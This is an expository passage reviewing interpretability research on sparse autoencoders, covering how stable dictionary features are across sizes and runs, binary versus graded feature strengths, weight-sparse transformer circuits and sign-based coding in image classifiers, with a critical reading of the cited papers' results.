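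Real autoencoders are usually too small to include every feature. Peng and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions on the data and sparsity, larger dictionaries recover more features, starting with the most prevalent. They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had matches in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was mostly 0% and never above 15%.

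Broad features sometimes disappeared as the dictionary grew and returned when it grew further. This pattern contradicts the common view that larger dictionaries only split features into narrower ones. It is also compatible with the disagreement Paulo and Belrose found, because a larger dictionary can keep stable common features while adding rare ones that vary between runs.

Agreement between dictionaries doesn't prove that they are correct. If two features always occur together, no autoencoder can separate them using only the activations, so every dictionary may contain the same merged feature. The tests also used embedding models, so they don't show how stable features are in the inner layers of a language model.

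### Which cosines would survive a change of dictionary?

The lower limit on average overlap stays the same under any change, because it depends only on the numbers of features and dimensions. But as with the token vectors, we learn almost nothing about the model from a measurement close to the limit.

Nearest-neighbour cosines depend on the autoencoder used to find the features. They changed by a factor of 2.7 when OrtSAE added its orthogonality penalty, and they rise when an autoencoder assigns more directions to a circle. Average cosines also depend on the sparsity setting. Costa and Tolooshams found that allowing more active features generally lowered the average absolute cosine, except in the most restricted encoders. Effective interference depends on the dictionary too. If a dictionary replaces separate "red" and "square" features with a single "red square" feature, the interference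 between the two disappears even though the model hasn't changed.

The best candidates are cosines between frequent features that recur across random starts, dictionary sizes and training data. Even these features must match very closely from one dictionary to another. If a feature's directions in two dictionaries have a cosine of 0.95, they are about 18 degrees apart. When both features in a pair shift this much, the angle between them can change by up to about 36 degrees.

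| Cosine between matched directions | Angle between them | Possible cosine in the second dictionary for a pair orthogonal in the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 37° | −0.96 to 0.96 |
| 0.95 | 18° | −0.59 to 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 8° | −0.28 to 0.28 |

These are worst cases. If the two shifts are unrelated, a match of 0.95 multiplies the pair's cosine by only about 0.95², or 0.90, so 0.60 becomes about 0.54. But absorption and composition mix related features, which turns their directions towards each other or apart. So the cosines between related concepts, which are the most interesting ones, are also the most sensitive to a change of dictionary.

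## Are concepts in trained networks simply on or off?

A concept with a binary codeword need not have a binary activation (one that is always zero or one). The 50-neuron network learned nearly binary codewords, but its features could have any strength between −1 and 1. An on-off concept can also have a direction spread unevenly over every neuron.

### What a graded strength could carry

In most sparse autoencoders, an active feature can have a wide range of strengths. The strength could reflect intensity, such as how angry a review is, or confidence, such as how likely a short text is to be French. It could also be affected by interference or by a second concept that the autoencoder failed to separate from the first.

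*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature in SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters. In the top 70% of its range, the feature responded to documentation inside Python code, but at lower strengths it responded to many kinds of unrelated text. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which uses autoencoder features to measure concepts in text, ignores how strongly a feature is active by default because researchers do not yet understand strength well.

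Rounding would lose some of this information. Suppose a feature's strength, when active, has mean μ and variance σ². The best constant replacement is μ, and it loses a share

σ² / (μ² + σ²)

of the feature's average squared strength. The share is zero if the feature is truly on-off, a quarter if the strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half if it follows an exponential distribution.

An autoencoder can reduce this loss by splitting the feature. If it uses one on-off feature for "slightly angry" and another for "very angry", at strengths of ¼ and ¾, the loss for an even spread falls from a quarter to a sixteenth. On-off features can therefore describe a graded property, but they need more directions.

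### Training features to be binary

Quirke and colleagues built binary versions of two tools, the sparse autoencoder and the transcoder, which predicts the output of one of the model's feedforward blocks from its input. Both tools keep the k largest readings on each input, and the binary versions then replace every positive reading with 1. The prediction is therefore an unweighted sum of at most k learned directions, plus a bias.

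A step function is flat everywhere except at the jump, so it gives gradient descent no signal. To train through it, the researchers computed the output with the step function but updated the weights using the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve.

The experiments used SmolLM2-135M and the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, mostly with 10 billion tokens of training text. Most used skip-transcoders, which add a linear function of the block's input to the prediction. Graded information can bypass the binary features through this linear function, so these experiments do not force all information into on-off form.

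To score a feature, the language model Llama 3.1 wrote an explanation from 40 passages that activated it. It then judged 50 other activating passages and 50 random ones that did not activate the feature. In the "detection" test it judged whether a passage contained an activation, and in the "fuzzing" test whether a highlighted word was one. Both use the F1 score,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN count true positives, false positives and false negatives. A judge who always answers yes gets 0.67.

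When all features counted equally, binary features in SmolLM2-135M matched or beat continuous ones in every layer and at every k. But the binary versions predicted the activations less accurately, raised the model's next-word loss more when inserted into it, and had more features that were active extremely often. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature was on for over half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, while no continuous feature was on for more than 10%.

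Weighting the scores by how often each feature is active changes the comparison. Suppose 99 features are each on for 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, while one is on for 50% and scores 0.5. Their plain average is 0.90, but their weighted average is 0.57. With this weighting, continuous features scored slightly better than binary ones in SmolLM2-135M. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information from the weak activations had moved into the frequent features. They conclude that neurons and features with several meanings may be unavoidable, and they do not recommend binary features for most purposes.

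An appendix reports the opposite for SmolLM2-1.7B, where binary features stayed ahead even after weighting.

| Score for SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted | 0.702 | 0.670 |

These numbers come from a single training run with k = 32, but they make the negative conclusion less certain. Three of the four continuous scores are also roughly equal to, or only modestly above, the score a judge would get by always answering yes.

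Another test measured how well simple classifiers, trained on a few features, could detect concepts. Binary transcoders averaged 69.0 over four layers of SmolLM2-135M, and continuous ones averaged 67.3. After the transcoders were trained further to match the model's predictions, the averages were 69.5 and 67.6. The paper's text says binary features did worse before this further training, but its table shows them ahead in three of the four layers.

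An explanation can also fit less well than its high scores suggest. One binary feature was explained as detecting forms of the verb "search", and the explanation scored perfectly even though the feature stayed off for several uses of the word. The test missed this because it used a random sample of the passages where the feature was off, and few of those mention searching.

### A penalty on frequent and correlated features

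Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, address the frequent features directly. Their autoencoder has no fixed number of active features. A feature is on when its reading is zero or higher, and the training again uses the slope of the sigmoid. The loss is

reconstruction error + α × (H + D),

where α is 10⁻⁷ by default. Both penalties depend on a batch of 512 inputs instead of a single one. If feature i is on for a fraction pᵢ of the batch, the first penalty is

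H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A feature that is on for 30% of inputs adds 0.52 to H, and one that is on for 1% adds 0.07. The second penalty, D, adds up the absolute covariances between different features and discourages them from switching on together.

The paper calls H an entropy, a measure of information in bits. As a check, the researchers generated vectors by adding up a random subset of r perpendicular directions, using a coin flip to decide whether to include each one. Such data has r bits of entropy, and the autoencoder's estimates came close to r, though they were too high without the penalties. This shows that the method works on features that are binary by design, but real features may not be binary.

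The language-model experiments used autoencoders trained on four layers of Llama 3.2-1B and one layer of Llama 3.2-3B, with four times as many features as dimensions. The table shows results for layer 11 of the 1B model, judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Active features | Features with a non-zero score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.010 | 2,065 | 1,177 | 0.232 |
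| Gated ReLU | 0.010 | 1,226 | 976 | 0.531 |
| TopK | 0.008 | 3,417 | 2,540 | 0.440 |
| Binary | 0.010 | 5,464 | 3,882 | 0.360 |

Cho and colleagues emphasise the number of interpretable features, which was highest for the binary autoencoder in four of the five layers. TopK found more in layer 5 of the smaller model, and it had a higher average score and a lower reconstruction error in all five layers. The researchers attribute the binary autoencoder's lower scores to complex features that are hard to put into words, and report that it scores best once they remove some low-scoring features. That comparison is weak evidence, because removing low scores raises any average.

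They also report little loss of information compared with other autoencoders, but a separate compression test suggests the loss is large. The test stored only the positions where a feature differed from its usual state, which is enough to recover the whole binary code. With the default penalties, the reconstructed vectors had cosines of 0.68 to 0.82 with the originals. Even after the best rescaling, a vector with a cosine of 0.82 accounts for only 67% of the original's squared length, and one with 0.68 for 46%.

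Allowing more than two levels recovers some of this loss. Cho and colleagues combined groups of bits into numbers between 0 and 1, so that each decoder direction could have several strengths. Going from one bit to two cut the reconstruction error in layer 11 by 30%, from 0.0110 to 0.0077, and going from two to four cut it by another 14%. The number of active features fell from 5,464 to 2,841, as expected if the one-bit version had split graded properties such as colour values into several features. But each additional bit also gives the encoder another set of weights, so finer strengths may not account for the whole improvement.

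### Do the two papers measure the same thing?

Both papers report "interpretability" scores, but the scores favour different features. Quirke and colleagues penalise an explanation that also fits passages where the feature is off. Cho and colleagues test only whether the explanation fits held-out words that strongly activate the feature, so an explanation as broad as "a word in a sentence" could score perfectly.

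They also need a strength for every feature to choose those words, although their features have none. They use log₂ |b − p|, where b is 1 if the feature is on and 0 if it is off, and p is the fraction of inputs on which it is on. This value is high when a rare feature is on, but also when a feature that is on 90% of the time is off. A very frequent feature can therefore look like a rare one, so the measure is a poor test of whether very frequent features have disappeared.

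The two results on frequent features are nevertheless compatible. Quirke and colleagues fixed the number of active features per input and did not penalize how often each feature was active, while Cho and colleagues did penalize this. The two groups also studied different models and mostly different activations. The papers agree more clearly on reconstruction, which in both was worse with binary features than with TopK.

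### Replacing strengths inside a network

Neither paper shows whether the original model uses the strengths. Testing this requires changing them while the model runs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small language models they had trained on Python code with most weights set to zero. A single neuron or channel in such models often corresponds to one concept, so the test needs no autoencoder.

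For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed every part of the model that the task did not need. They then replaced each remaining activation with a step function that outputs one of two values, and adjusted these functions by training. This often worked, but not for all tasks. The results were noisy, but among models with the same number of non-zero weights, those with more parameters were generally easier to make binary.

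Strength mattered in one task, where the model had to decide whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. The model detects opening brackets, averages the detections over the preceding text and writes the result to a single channel. The channel's strength represents how deeply the list is nested. A later step compares that strength with a threshold to choose between one bracket and two.

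The average also depends on the length of the text. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give the same average as one in 10. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Placing an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list could also make the model close too many. The researchers predicted specific errors from the strength, which is strong evidence that the model uses it.

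Other features have a sign as well as a strength. In the circuit for closing quotation marks, one neuron is positive after a double quote and negative after a single quote. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) allows for such features by combining an on-off gate with a strength that can be negative.

### Signs and sizes of single neurons

In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that image classifiers depend far more on the signs of their neurons' outputs than on the sizes. In one test, they kept the signs from the original run but replaced the size of every neuron's output with a random number. A ResNet-18, a standard image network, still classified 93–95% of images correctly. But flipping 20% of the signs reduced accuracy to about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

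If a layer's outputs are normally distributed, flipping 20% of the signs changes them about as much as randomising every size. The cosine with the original vector is 0.60 in the first case and 2/π, or 0.64, in the second. However, the errors from flipped signs spread to later layers, whereas the other test restores the correct signs at every layer. Göring and colleagues acknowledge this deliberate asymmetry, but it exaggerates the difference between the effects of changing signs and changing sizes.

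Restoring the signs did not preserve accuracy in every network. In a plain feedforward network without the ResNet's additions, random sizes reduced accuracy by about 32 to 36 percentage points with three common activation functions and by about 2 points with the fourth, tanh.

Classification is also an easy test. In a layer of n neurons whose signs tend to favour the right class, the combined support for that class grows in proportion to n, while the random effect of the neurons' sizes grows only like √n. A wide layer can therefore choose the right class without accurate sizes, but it might not be able to output an accurate quantity. The test also concerns single neurons, and if concepts share neurons, the sign of one neuron does not show whether any particular concept is on.

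### Which theorems carry over to graded features?

The evidence points to a mixture of on-off and graded features, and Quirke and colleagues suggest a similar mixture for future autoencoders. This does not affect results about how many directions fit in a layer, because those results do not involve feature strengths. Shi and colleagues point out that guarantees for readouts depend on the distribution of feature values and the permitted error.

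Impossibility results for on-off concepts usually apply to graded ones too, because strengths that can take any value from 0 to 1 include 0 and 1. A readout that has to detect every set of graded concepts must also detect every on-off set, so it needs at least as many neurons as one that only handles on-off concepts.

Guarantees for on-off concepts can fail, because a weak concept has to stand out against interference from strong ones. Suppose a matched readout must detect every concept of strength s or more, and the active concepts have mean squared strength r². With a threshold of s/2, the earlier estimate for random directions becomes

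k ≤ (s²/r²) × n / (8 ln m).

The table applies this to a million concepts on 4,096 neurons, with strengths spread evenly over each range.

| Strength of active concepts | Concepts that can be active at once |
|---|---|
| Always 1 | 37 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 16 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1 |

Much of the loss comes from the simple readout, because recording the concepts' strengths takes little extra information. Identifying 37 active concepts takes 594 bits, and giving each concept one of eight equally likely strengths adds only 3 × 37 = 111 bits. With 256 values per neuron, this raises the minimum number of neurons from 75 to 89. A readout that subtracts the strong concepts first could do better.

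Theorems about computing ANDs are harder to apply to graded concepts, because "dog and piano" has no single correct value when both concepts are at half strength. The formula ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs zero in that case, just as it would if one of them were absent. These theorems can still apply after a network has turned a graded quantity into a yes-or-no decision, as the bracket circuit does when it compares nesting depth with a threshold.
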